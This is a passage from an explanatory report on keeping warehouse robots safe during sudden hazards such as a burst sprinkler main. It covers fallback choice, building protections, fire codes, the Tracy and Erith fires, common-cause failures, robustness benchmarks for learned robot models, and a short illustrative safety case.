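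Setting down the load is rarely the right choice here. A shelf in the aisle blocks the robots behind it, and its lower goods may get wet, which could form the cat litter paste. But for an arm holding a heavy part above a bench, setting the part down may well be the best choice, because a part resting on the bench can't fall when the power fails.

### A fixed fallback or one chosen by a model

The simplest automatic method is to try fallbacks in a fixed order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that first tries a safe stop, then reverses to an earlier safe state, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks for human help. It moves to the next step only if the current one fails. This makes the robot predictable, but if a completed stop counts as success, a robot that stops in a fire exit will not try reversing. The stop is also verified only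 for states inside the operating envelope.

A model that interprets the scene could recognise the exit and might also cope with hazards that nobody listed, but it could also dismiss a real danger. The fleet in the previous section produced about 43,800 false alarms and 40 real ones a year. If a model made the same errors as GPT-4 in the air-taxi test, it would prevent about 39,400 needless fallbacks but dismiss about four real alarms. At the 1 in 100 chance of injury assumed earlier for each robot caught by a leak, those dismissals would cause about 0.044 injuries a year. The model would reduce injuries overall if more than about one in 900,000 needless fallbacks hurt someone.

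This comparison is rough because the error rates come from written scenes about aircraft. It also leaves out errors shared by robots that use the same model. If the model misclassifies the water as a reflection, it may send all ten robots the wrong way at once. Still, the comparison explains why *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* asks developers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides.

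Splitting the decision between a fixed rule and the learned model is better than giving all of it to either. The robot slows down immediately, unless it is on a crossing, which it clears first. The rule then excludes unacceptable fallbacks based on a few measured conditions. With four yes-or-no inputs (rising water, poor grip, people on the exit route and a working network), there are 16 cases, and a team can test every one. A missing input counts as the worse answer. The model may choose among the remaining fallbacks, but it can't cancel an alarm from a leak sensor or a slip monitor. If it doesn't choose in time, the robot takes the first acceptable fallback on a fixed list.

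This limits the damage when the model misreads a scene, but it also makes the robot less flexible. If a faulty leak sensor excludes the only dry way out, the robot can't use it, even if the model correctly classifies the floor as dry. In some of the 16 cases, the rule may also exclude every fallback. Before the robots start work, the team should find those cases and change the site, for example by adding a refuge bay halfway along the aisle.

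## Protecting people when the robot is wrong, and restarting afterwards

A fixed rule for choosing fallbacks can choose the wrong one if its inputs are wrong, and a learned model can misinterpret a scene in ways that nobody tested. People near a robot therefore need some protections that work even when the robot is completely wrong about its surroundings. Most of these are simple, and several are part of the building rather than the robot.

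### Protections that need no judgement

If nobody can enter an aisle while robots are driving in it, a robot that mistakes water for a reflection may damage shelving but can't hit anyone. Fogliazza and colleagues call limiting access "probably the most important measure". In their shared workspace, most of the unexpected dangerous conditions arose while the robot was working by itself, not during the tasks it was meant to share with people. The equivalent in the invented warehouse is a picker taking a shortcut through a robot aisle.

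A switch on the aisle gate can cut the robots' drive power when someone opens the gate, but a robot on a wet floor would still slide. A steel barrier between the aisle and a walkway stops the robot even on a slippery floor, provided the barrier can absorb the 1,000 joules of kinetic energy of a loaded robot at top speed. Barriers can trap people, so the gates have to open from the inside without a key.

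A certified safety scanner measures distances and cuts the drive power when anything is inside a fixed zone. It doesn't classify what it detects, so a worker in an unfamiliar vest triggers it just as a pallet does. The invented site's 1.2-metre zone is too short on a wet floor. A 2.8-metre zone would be long enough, but the robot would then stop for every person and every other robot inside it, which might make it useless in a busy aisle.

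Force limits reduce the harm when everything else has failed to prevent contact. If a robot of mass *m* hits a person who is pinned against a rack, and its padded bumper compresses by a distance *s*, the average force is

*F* = *mv*²/2*s*.

For a 500 kg robot with a 5 cm bumper, this gives 20,000 newtons at 2 m/s and 1,250 newtons at 0.5 m/s. Even the lower force equals the weight of a 127 kg person. Force limits therefore suit light arms much better than loaded mobile robots.

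A site can also restrict what the robots carry. Fire and Rescue NSW, the New South Wales fire service, opposes storing flammable gases, liquids or solids in any top-loading system, the type that grid robots serve (*Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*, 2024). Keeping these materials out protects people even if the robots drop or crush something.

Finally, a site-wide stop lets one person halt all 100 robots for a reason no designer thought of. Engineers should build it so that a robot may continue normal work only while it keeps receiving permission, because a stop command sent over a broken network never arrives. For evacuations, the site needs a separate "clear" command that sends robots off the escape routes before they stop.

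### What fire codes require

Staff may forget about the robots in an emergency, so it makes sense to connect the robots directly to the fire alarm and to a switch that detects water flowing in the sprinkler pipes. Some US fire codes already require this. City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Fire Code* (2021) is a local edition of the International Fire Code, which many US states and cities adopt with changes. The Seattle code requires a manual emergency shutdown switch wherever automated racks hold high-piled goods. In areas larger than 500 square feet (46 m²), shutdown must also start automatically when water flows in the sprinklers or the fire detection system activates, where the building has those systems.

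Under the code, the fire official must approve the details of the shutdown, but robots don't have to clear the exits first. However, a separate rule forbids obstructing aisles and exit doors, so a robot that stops in a doorway to comply with the shutdown rule arguably violates this one. The code requires an approved shutdown "process" to "commence", which seems to allow a short delay. A site could ask the official to approve a process in which robots leave the escape routes and then stop.

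It isn't always clear which robots the requirement covers. The *2015 IFC* (2016), an earlier edition of the model code, defines automated rack storage as a stocking method in which mechanical or electronic devices control the movement of "pallets, products, apparatus or systems". Read literally, this definition could include a robot that carries shelves across an open floor. New York City's *Chapter 23* uses a narrower definition, which refers to stocking racks and retrieving goods from them, so it probably excludes a robot that moves carts around a dock. The operator should ask the fire official, but connecting the robots is sensible either way.

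Some robotic warehouses can't meet the standard rules. The International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the model code, says these sites can use full-scale fire tests to show that another design performs equally well. A reviewer then has to read the building's approved design to learn how its shutdown works, because the general code won't describe it.

Fire crews can't assume that robots will move out of their way either. *Top Loading ASRS Pre incident Planning*, a checklist for crews preparing for fires in grid warehouses, includes the question "Are robots recalled to staging on fire alarm?" It also covers where the staging areas are and whether firefighters can reach the top of the grid. A site should settle these points with the fire service before a fire.

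The link can also trigger by mistake. The Town of Brunswick, Maine, published an investigator's report on a fire protection system that activated when there was no fire and no water was flowing through the sprinklers. The investigator blamed a faulty electronic card that monitors the flow and pressure switches. The robots' response to a sprinkler signal must therefore also be acceptable on an ordinary working day.

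Seattle's code also limits dead-end aisles in most buildings other than shops to 50 feet (about 15 metres), with an exception for very wide ones. The invented warehouse's aisle in the previous section was open at only one end and 50 metres long, more than three times the limit if people needed it to reach an exit. Opening the far end would give people and robots another way out, and the robots furthest inside might no longer have to choose between waiting in the water and driving into an evacuation.

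### Tracy, 11 June 2026

A sprinkler link depends on the sprinklers having water, and at a medical supply warehouse in Tracy, California, they apparently had none when a fire destroyed the building. Several hundred battery-powered robots were inside, but the fire began on or near the roof and was not a robot accident. The City of Tracy's *Fire at Medline Industries Facility Incident Update* (2026), which runs to the end of July, gives no cause.

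*Chief*, by Vaziri, Toledo and colleagues for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, is the most detailed account. The fire pump was running, but a gauge showed zero pressure. Almost no water came out of the first hydrant firefighters tried, and neither of the building's sprinkler systems appeared to have activated. The city's supply was working normally, but crews had to connect to it about 1,600 feet (490 metres) away and needed two engines to move the water. The fire chief said flames engulfed the whole building, which covered about a million square feet (93,000 m²), within about 20 minutes.

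An outside company had tested the sprinklers in January and found no problems, according to ABC News' *Officials say sprinklers at medical equipment warehouse didn't work during blaze* (2026). The cause of the failure is unknown, so the test may have missed a fault that was already there, or the fault may have developed later. A simple formula shows why the interval between tests matters. If hidden faults occur at a rate *λ* per year and tests every *T* years find and fix all of them, the chance that the protection is broken at a random moment is about

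*λT*/2.

With one hidden fault every ten years and a test every year, this is 5%. To reach 1%, the site would have to test about every ten weeks. These numbers are illustrative. A test that only confirms the pump is running would have found nothing wrong at Tracy on the day of the fire.

The failure also shows a weakness in relying on a flow switch. Under the Seattle storage rules, a large area with sprinklers doesn't need a separate fire detection system. A flow switch may then be the only device that can shut down the robots automatically, and it won't trigger if the pipes are empty. A lack of water would therefore disable both the sprinklers and the automatic shutdown. Tracy isn't under Seattle's code, and officials haven't described what Medline's robots did or how they were connected, so it isn't known whether this happened in that fire. A site can avoid the problem by adding smoke or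 heat detectors that also trigger the shutdown.

About 120 people were in the building and none was hurt. Medline, which ran the building, told the city that its emergency plan had worked as designed and that it had held an evacuation drill in April, but CBS News' *Medline employee speaks out after Tracy warehouse fire* (2026) reports one employee's account of confusion, fear and a lack of evacuation plans. Both accounts could be true, since people can be frantic and still get out in time. The employee's account is the better one to plan around, so robots should be ready for people to appear in any aisle, whatever the evacuation map shows.

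Fire codes generally require large warehouses to have working hydrants and sprinklers, according to a fire protection specialist in a report carried by DLN News (2026). But responsibility for a building's protections can also be unclear, because one company may own the building while another uses it. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of homeowner injured by Tracy warehouse fire* (2026) announces a negligence claim against both Medline, the tenant, and Prologis, the owner. The law firm represents the homeowner, and these are only allegations. A robot operator that rents its warehouse should find out who maintains the fire pump before filling in the "owner" column of its assumption table.

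### Why two protections may count as little more than one

At Tracy, the sprinklers and hydrants depended on the same private water system. Risk Logic's *Warehouse Fire Protection Reliability*, a consultancy's analysis of the fire, lists pump reliability, valve supervision and the on-site water supply among the critical influences on how far a fire grows. A fault in any of these can disable more than one device.

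Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that each of two protections fails once in every 100 times it is needed, so *p* = 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

*p*² = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each protection's failures come from causes that disable both. The probability of losing both becomes

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

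With *β* = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925. The tenth of failures that share a cause account for over 90% of that total, and they make a double failure nearly eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

Adding a third protection that shares the same causes of failure improves the figure only to about once in 1,000. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% gives about once in 5,000 with two protections. Separating the two protections is therefore a better use of money than buying a third.

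Even the figure of once in 925 understates the risk during a flood, because it averages over wet and dry days. Suppose the invented site needs its protections 1,000 times a year, 40 of those times during leaks. It will then average one shared failure a year. If water is the only shared cause, that failure always happens during a leak, so the chance of losing both protections when they are needed is about 1 in 40 on a wet floor, compared with about 1 in 12,000 on a dry one. An operator could collect months of excellent dry-floor records without learning anything about the wet-floor figure.

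The burst main can affect almost every protection at the invented site, though it can affect some of them only if the builders placed equipment badly.

| Protection | What it depends on | How the burst main can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate switch | Brakes that grip | The robot loses power but slides on |
| Scanner on the robot | A clear window; grip; a person tall enough to cross the beam | Spray covers the window; the robot overruns its zone; a fallen person lies below the beam |
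| Leak sensors in the floor | Power and a dry cable joint | Water gets into the joint or trips the circuit |
| Site-wide stop by radio | The network | Water reaches the network cabinet |
| Flow switch on the sprinkler main | Water moving past the switch | The pipe breaks upstream of the switch |
| Steel barrier | Sound fixings | Nothing in the short term |

Suppose the leak sensors and the network cabinet share an electrical circuit, and the cabinet stands on the floor. Within a minute or two, water from a leaking pipe could trip that circuit, shutting off the leak sensors and the radio, while spray from the same pipe covers the scanners. Staff in a control room might see no sign of a problem in the aisle.

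Good design makes the robots stop when these silent failures occur. Certified scanners normally treat a dirty window as a fault and cut the drive power, and a fleet controller can assume there is water when a leak sensor stops reporting. But ten robots with wet scanners then stop wherever they are, possibly in the way of people leaving, and stopping comes too late for any robot that is already sliding. The site should put the cabinet above any likely water level, give the leak sensors their own power supply, and keep at least one protection, such as the barrier, that depends on neither electricity nor wheel grip.

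### Should a learned model ever decide when to stop?

None of these protections uses a learned model, and an article in EHS Today argues that none ever should. Its reasoning is that nobody fully understands how a learned model will behave in every situation, so a model that decides whether to stop for a worker has no true fail-safe. The article also cites performance levels, which rate how reliably a safety function works, including when parts of it fail. A high rating requires the function to work whether or not the navigation model interprets the scene correctly.

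The common-cause formula strengthens this argument. If the same model steers the robot and decides when to stop it, failing to detect a person causes both errors. The shared fraction *β* is then close to 1, and the formula gives a double failure about once in 100, so the second function adds almost no protection. Two models trained on the same images may not do much better. The makers of certified scanners and controllers would profit from a rule against learned safety functions, but that doesn't weaken the reasoning.

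The case for learned models is that fixed zones miss some hazards. A scanner with its beam 20 cm above the floor misses somebody lying in the water and can also miss a truck's raised forks. No sensor on the robot can detect a picker behind a rack. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes cameras mounted on the building that cover such blind spots and slow or stop robots when someone approaches. If a camera detects the picker two seconds before they step out, a robot at top speed has 4 metres of extra warning, enough to stop even on the wet floor.

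NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, a testing and inspection company, successfully inspected one such concept, in which cameras guard an automated forklift as it loads trailers. The inspection is some evidence in the concept's favor, but it doesn't show that the system has operated safely in practice, and NVIDIA sells the platform the system runs on.

In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues more broadly against fixed zones, which he thinks suited arms in cages. He wants zones that grow and shrink as robots and people move, and he prefers arrays of varied, cheaper sensors to expensive certified components. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, a robot safety company that would benefit from such a change. Still, a simple calculation gives his point about sensors some support. Two cheap sensors that each fail once in 30 demands, with a tenth of their failures shared, fail together about once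 in 236 demands, less often than a single device that fails once in 100. The result depends heavily on the shared fraction, though, and smoke could raise that fraction close to 1 for an array of cameras.

The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Sharif also wants a "deterministic safety kernel" that behaves predictably when the learned perception fails. They disagree mainly over whether a learned model may relax a limit that a conventional device would have imposed. NVIDIA's system is meant to slow robots when somebody enters an area and to allow higher speeds when it classifies the area as clear.

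These two uses carry very different risks. At the blind corners of the invented warehouse, the robots have a fixed limit of 1.27 m/s. If a camera that can only lower this limit misses a picker, the robot can still stop within 1.2 metres on the wet floor. If the camera can raise the limit to 2 m/s and misses the picker, the robot needs 2.6 metres, so the error removes protection that the site would have had without a camera.

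Learned models should generally be allowed to lower a robot's speed limit but not raise it, so the permitted speed is the lower of the conventional limit and the model's limit. The site then gives up some of the speed that NVIDIA promises, and needless stops can be dangerous. The benefit also disappears if managers start to rely on the cameras and let people into aisles that used to be closed. A model should be allowed to raise the limit only when the evidence for it is as strong as the evidence for the protection it replaces, which is hard to show for a model that has to work in smoke or spray.

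### Who may restart the robots

After an emergency, the robots are stopped and orders are piling up. The RECOLL results mentioned earlier suggest that this is one of the most dangerous times, so the restart needs as much planning as the stop.

The fire service hands back a building when its own work is finished. This does not mean the machinery is safe, so permission to run the robots is a separate decision. At Tracy, the fire authority ended its command at 8 a.m. on 17 June, six days after the fire began, and formally handed responsibility for the site back to Medline and its clean-up contractor. The investigation continued, and fire crews remained available in case the fire rekindled.

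At the invented site, the facilities manager should first confirm that people can safely work in the building. A named restart manager, who should not be responsible for the day's orders, then decides whether to restart the robots. Each owner in the assumption table should be able to block the restart over the assumption in their own row. Switching off the sprinklers needs similar control, given what happened at Andover.

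Robots should not restart by themselves when the power or the network comes back, because they could resume their old plans and drive into people mopping the aisle. Staff should also copy the robots' logs before resetting anything, since the logs may be the only record of what the models detected.

### What to inspect and which assumptions to recheck

The inspection has to cover the building as well as the robots:

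- Technicians check each robot's battery housing, connectors, brakes, bumper and scanner window. Any robot that stood in water stays away from the chargers and the other robots until someone has examined its battery.
- Warehouse staff look for leaning racks, soaked cartons that could collapse and products that have leaked.
- The facilities manager confirms that the sprinkler valves are open and the tank is full, and measures the pressure at the far end of the pipes. The gauge at Tracy is the reason for not trusting the sound of a pump.
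- Someone triggers every leak sensor, gate switch and alarm link in turn and watches a robot respond.

The NFPA, the US association that writes many fire protection standards, defines an impairment as a condition in which all or part of a fire protection system is out of order and might not work in a fire. The site shouldn't charge robots during an impairment, because charging can start a fire, as it did at Andover. If the site can't wait, it should charge as few robots as possible, where someone is watching them.

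The owners then go through the assumption table row by row, since conditions in a dried-out building may still be outside those the robots were designed for. Dried cat litter can leave a film that reduces grip, and floor markers may have peeled. The aisles may contain fans, hoses and plastic sheeting that the robots were never tested with, along with contractors who have never worked near them. The clean-up also changes the surroundings suddenly, and the learned models' training data may cover it no better than it covered the flood.

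Developers should wait until the robots are working normally again before installing a new model trained on images from the flood. If the model and the floor change on the same day and a robot then misses its stopping point, nobody will know which change was responsible.

### Returning in stages

The robots should return to service gradually, so that a mistake in the inspection affects one robot before it can affect a hundred. The numbers below are illustrative.

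| Stage | Robots | Top speed | People | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, driven remotely in a closed aisle | Raised in steps to 2 m/s | None in the aisle | Every emergency stop from 2 m/s, loaded and empty, takes at most 1.1 m |
| 2 | Ten, in the same aisle | 0.5 m/s | None in the aisle | One shift with no slip alarm or position error |
| 3 | Fifty, in five aisles | 1.27 m/s | Trained pickers at their stations | Two shifts with no unexplained alarm |
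| 4 | All 100 | 2 m/s, or 1.27 m/s at blind corners | Normal access | Daily review for the first two weeks |

Stage 1 uses emergency stops because gentle driving would not reveal a slippery floor. The driver has to repeat them along the whole aisle, since the residue may cover only part of it. After any slip or unexplained alarm, the site returns to the previous stage until somebody finds the cause. Stage 2 also needs a test of the "clear" command, in which all ten robots leave the aisle together.

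A staged return reduces output for several shifts, and managers will want to skip steps. They will find it easier to wait if the site can send out orders some other way. Ocado did this after three grid robots collided and started a fire at its Erith warehouse in London on 16 July 2021. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), staff evacuated the building, the sprinklers worked, nobody was injured and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Two days later, the site was delivering orders from a separate delivery area while other warehouses took over some of the work. The robots returned to the grid and fulfilled their first orders the following week.

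This is the company's own account, and it gives no details of the inspection or of any change to the system that had let three robots collide. A restart at Erith needed such a change most of all, because repairing the grid alone would not prevent another collision.

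## Testing the robot and judging whether the evidence is enough

Before robots start work, or return to it after an emergency, somebody has to decide whether there is enough evidence that they are safe. Wet-floor tests give good evidence about how robots handle wet floors, but much weaker evidence about how they handle a change that nobody at the supplier or the site has thought of. No one can write a test for such a change directly, but testers can come closer by using conditions the designers didn't expect. Statistics can put a limit on what a record without failures proves.

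### Surprising the designers

A developer who knows that the approval test involves water will prepare the robot for water, so an independent tester can learn more by keeping a whole class of hazard secret. Suppose the tester at the invented warehouse lists eight classes and withholds two of them, powders and smoke, while the designers train and tune the robots on the other six. If the robots then respond safely in 95% of tests with the known classes and 60% with the secret ones, 60% is the better estimate of how often they would respond safely to an unforeseen hazard. Even that may be too high, because the tester foresaw powders and smoke, and a hazard that nobody foresaw may be harder for the robots to handle.

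Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers and a test dataset that the developers never train on. Randomly splitting one collection of images wouldn't be enough, since both halves would contain the same hazards. A secret class also works only once, because after the designers have seen the results they will prepare for powders too, and the tester will need a new secret class.

*RoboArena* (2025) describes a way to test robots without letting the designers choose the tests. Evaluators at several institutions pick their own tasks and scenes, then compare two learned policies (the models that choose a robot's actions) without knowing which is which. The method ranks policies by task performance, not safety, but a warehouse operator could copy it by asking staff from another site to set up the hazards.

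Simulation is the cheapest way to test a sudden change partway through a run. Engineers can lower the friction coefficient on ten metres of aisle from 0.5 to 0.1 at a random moment, repeat this ten thousand times and measure how far each robot travels after the change. Language models can write such scenarios in bulk, but Zheng and colleagues warn that some may include impossible conditions, which make a test misleading. They prefer to measure how well a set of tests covers the relevant objects, positions, movements and conditions rather than count scenarios. Engineers also need to check the simulated floor against real braking tests, because an error in it would affect every run.

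On the real floor, testers can wet a closed aisle, drop a carton 80 cm ahead of a robot and put dummies where people might stand. They should also disable sensors while the robot is moving. A frozen camera image is harder to notice than the black image from a covered camera, because it looks normal. Five of the six protections in the previous section's table can lose power or signal. Testers should disable these five in all ten possible pairs, starting with any pair that shares a circuit.

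A site drill also tests the people. At Andover, staff called the fire service late and turned the sprinklers off, which no test of a robot would have revealed. In an unannounced drill, a safety officer opens a sprinkler test valve during a night shift without telling the control room or the robot supplier. The fire service and anyone who might enter the aisle must know about the drill, and someone with a stop button watches the robots throughout. The officer records when the alarm arrives, how fast the robots are moving then, whether any robot waits in an exit, and what the supervisor does if the radio is off.

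### Experiments that disturbed learned robots

Many published tests of this kind build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The best models now succeed at more than 90% of the ordinary tasks, so researchers have started adding disturbances to the tasks.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change, all made before the run began. A new background lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, by only about 5 percentage points from 97.1%. Moving the camera cut the rate to 59.7%, and starting the arm in a different posture cut it to 37.2%. Another model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when its arm started in a different posture.

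In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope when conditions change during a task, as they would if a pipe burst. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near its target. In one run, something then changed abruptly; for example, the target moved, the camera shifted or an obstacle appeared. All fourteen models did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 56.1% of the tasks it completed without the change failed with it. Letting the robot look at the scene more often changed the results but never removed the loss.

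*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the robot's own equipment. Its 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, include missing joint readings and delayed commands. When commands arrived five steps late, all seven models lost more than half of their normal success rate. When all joint readings were missing, three models kept at most 7% of their normal success rate, while the other four did about as well as when only a tenth were missing. A site therefore has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even if the robot and its sensors stay the same.

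OpenVLA-OFT took part in all three experiments and in *CALVIN-MAX*, which uses a different set of simulated tasks.

| Experiment | What the testers changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | One of seven kinds of condition, before the run | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | One of 22 inputs, commands or conditions | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One of eight conditions, during the run | 64.3% | 43.2% |
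| *CALVIN-MAX* | One of eight similar conditions, during the run | 57.2% | 47.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, Zhang and colleagues started from scenes that already contained some changes, and the *CALVIN-MAX* average includes cases where the planned change never happened. Still, the loss for one model ranges from about 10 points to 44, depending largely on which changes the testers chose. A supplier that quotes a single robustness figure should also have to list the changes used in the test.

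### Does it matter that the change is sudden?

*CALVIN-MAX* separates the effect of a change from the effect of its timing by running each case three times: with no change, with the change already in place when the instruction begins, and with the change arriving while the arm moves. Changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived midway than when they were present from the start, apparently because the arm had already done part of the task. For changes to the objects' positions or to the robot itself, timing made no detectable difference.

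This helps testers because it is much easier to change a scene beforehand than at the right moment during a run. But in a separate test of three models, Zhang and colleagues found 84 exceptions, in which a model succeeded when the camera was moved from the start but failed when it was moved midway. A test that only moved the camera beforehand would have missed these failures. The result may also not apply to mobile robots, because a robot that reaches a wet floor at 2 m/s has to lose speed there, while one that starts on it from rest does not.

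Tests should also continue after the robot appears to have coped. When a robot in *CALVIN-MAX* completed the affected instruction, it was still 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one while the change remained in place.

### Whether training on disturbances helps

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples that included varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting posture. The team generated the training examples with the same software as the test and didn't hold back any class of change from training, so the improvement is evidence about kinds of change that somebody had already listed.

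*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such gains spread to other hazards. It disturbs only the robot's hardware and setup, such as its camera mounting, control rate or gripper pads. When these disturbances were strongest, the average success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. Training on visual changes did not help with faults that left the camera image unchanged. A thin film of clear water is a similar problem because it hardly changes the image.

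Newer models do better on average. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the best model succeeded 85.3% of the time on six of the seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus*. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without retraining succeeded 69.6% of the time across all seven. The six newer models still did worst when cameras were moved, succeeding 58.3% of the time on average.

Real emergencies also involve more than one change at once. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes together, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than they would have predicted from its results with each one alone. A site that has tested spray and poor light separately therefore can't multiply the two success rates to estimate how often the robot will succeed under both.

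### Finished tasks and broken safety rules

All of these figures count finished tasks, so they can miss dangerous events along the way. *HLO-AMP* (2026) describes a learned controller for handling boxes that kept 98% of its normal success rate under pushes three times as strong as those in training. But even without stronger pushes, the controller dropped boxes at a rate of 26.8%. A run still counted as a success if the controller picked the box up again in time, even though the falling box would have hurt anyone whose foot was under it.

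Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, score safety separately from task success. They write rules in a formal language about hazards such as spills, collisions and steps done out of order, and a program checks every moment of a run against them. Across more than 23,000 runs, 6 to 21% of the successful ones broke a rule. Models without extra training looked 78 to 83% safe, largely because they often did nothing. When they did touch something, they broke a rule 30 to 54% of the time.

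After training on safe demonstrations, the violation rate for one model, π0.5, fell from 54% to 21% of active runs, and more demonstrations of the same sort did not close the remaining gap. A reviewer at a warehouse should ask for violations per hour of driving rather than per hour switched on, because otherwise a fleet that stands idle through half of its tests would look safer than it is.

Few of these runs involved real robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes 200 runs on physical arms, ten for each combination of model, task and condition, and reports large drops in performance when camera views were missing or contradicted each other. In the physical tests of *RobustVLA* (2025), ordinary models could not handle the scene when a neon light was added, and disturbed commands sometimes made the gripper knock over the bowl it was meant to grasp. Peng and colleagues found that their simulated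 and physical results only partly agreed.

None of the results described here comes from a mobile robot in a flood, braking on a wet floor near people leaving a building. *RoboAda* (2026) comes closest in one respect, because its testers made changes that no camera can reveal in advance, such as reducing the strength of the robot's response to 30% partway through a run. Chen and colleagues varied the friction of the objects, but only between half and twice the normal value, whereas the wet floor in the invented warehouse has a fifth of its dry grip. A reviewer can conclude from these results that learned models are fragile in unfamiliar conditions, but can't use them to estimate how often a robot would hurt someone.

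### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the invented warehouse works 2,000 shifts, or about 22 months, without a harmful event. If *p* is the chance of harm in any one shift and the shifts are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%. It is about 3/2,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The site works 1,095 shifts a year, so the bound corresponds to about 1.6 harmful events a year.

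Almost two years without an injury is thus compatible with a true rate of more than one injury a year. The fleet in the earlier injury calculation, with 0.473 expected injuries a year, would have about a 42% chance of going that long without an injury. The site would need 30 years without an injury to lower the bound to one injury in ten years. Thirty sites could reach the same bound in one year without an injury, provided they really were similar.

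Small tests prove even less. Gao and colleagues point out that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 83.2%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that robot-arm researchers typically compare models on 20 to 30 real trials, and proposes combining these with simulated runs to get tighter bounds. That should help most where simulation predicts real results well, and nobody has shown that it does for a flooded aisle.

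### Estimating how many surprises remain

Harmless surprises are useful evidence too. Suppose staff wrote down every unexpected event in those 2,000 shifts, and 12 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next shift brings a kind nobody there has seen before at

12/2,000 = 0.6%,

or about 6.6 a year.

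A shift adds something new to the rest of the record if it contains a kind of event that appears in no other shift. If no two of these kinds fell in the same shift, this is true of 12 shifts out of 2,000, so a shift brings something new about 0.6% of the time. The rate should fall as the list gets longer. Because 12 is a small count, the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

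Both calculations rely on assumptions that a real site will struggle to meet:

- *The robots stay the same.* If the supplier installed a new model a month ago, only about 90 shifts describe the current robots, and the bound on harm rises from 1.6 events a year to about 36.
- *Staff record everything.* An unreported bruise turns a record with one injury into a clean one.
- *The categories are fixed in advance.* If someone files water, oil and wet cat litter under "slippery floor", three kinds seen once become one kind seen three times, and the Good–Turing figure falls from 6.6 to 4.9 although the site is no safer.
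- *Shifts are independent and alike.* A hundred robots on the same shift share a floor, a network and a model, so they don't count as a hundred separate trials.

A sudden change violates the last of these assumptions, because a shift with a burst main is unlike the others. At four leaks a year, the 2,000 shifts include about seven leaks. If nobody was hurt in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury per leak is 35%. The other 1,993 shifts barely affect that figure. A new kind of event could also suddenly become common if the site changed its stock or its roof began to leak, and the old count of surprises would not reflect this.

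Neither figure measures severity. The bound on harm counts a bruised shin and a death as one event each. A site could also have few surprises and still lose the whole building to one of them. The 12 surprises might all have been trivial, such as a balloon in an aisle, and the next could be a punctured aerosol can beside a charger.

Waiting for more shifts without an incident is therefore a poor way to learn about floods. A team can learn much faster by splitting the danger into parts it can test deliberately. If 300 loaded robots brake hard on a wetted stretch of floor and none overruns its protective zone, the chance of an overrun in those conditions is below about 1%. The team could collect that evidence in a few days. Someone then has to explain how such results together show that the site is safe.

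### A safety case for the burst main

Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. A safety case for the whole invented warehouse would be long, but one for just the burst main can be short.

The claim is that if a sprinkler main bursts over an aisle, the chance that a robot injures someone is at most 1 in 1,000. With four such leaks a year, that means at most one injury every 250 years on average. The argument is that the robots slow down quickly, can stop once they have slowed, keep out of the escape routes, and are unlikely to meet anyone in the few seconds before they slow. All the evidence in the table is invented.

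| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots receive an alarm within 3 seconds of water reaching the floor | 300 trips of the flow switch through its test valve, none late | A late alarm in a drill or a real leak |
| A robot slows to 0.5 m/s and can then stop within 30 cm | 300 loaded braking tests on the site's own wet floor | An effective grip below 0.1 |
| Robots don't wait in escape routes | Unannounced drills, including some without the radio | A robot left standing in an exit |
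| People enter the aisle only through a gate that cuts the robots' power | Gate records and an inspection of the barriers | A person in the aisle with no gate signal |

The weak point is the time before the robots have slowed. The alarm takes up to 3 seconds, the robot's reaction 0.3 seconds and braking from 2 to 0.5 m/s on the wet floor another 1.5, so for about 5 seconds a robot may be moving too fast. If somebody opens the gate then, cutting the power doesn't help much, because the robot can still slide. Suppose staff open each gate 20 times in a working day of 72,000 seconds. The chance that someone does so during those 5 seconds is

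20 × 5/72,000 = 0.14%.

The robots are about 5 metres apart and need up to 2.6 metres to stop, so at worst a robot would reach the person about half the time. The resulting probability is 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400, which meets the claim. Missed alarms would lengthen the dangerous period, but they would raise the probability only to about 1 in 1,300 if the flow switch fails in no more than 1% of leaks and staff notice the water within a minute.

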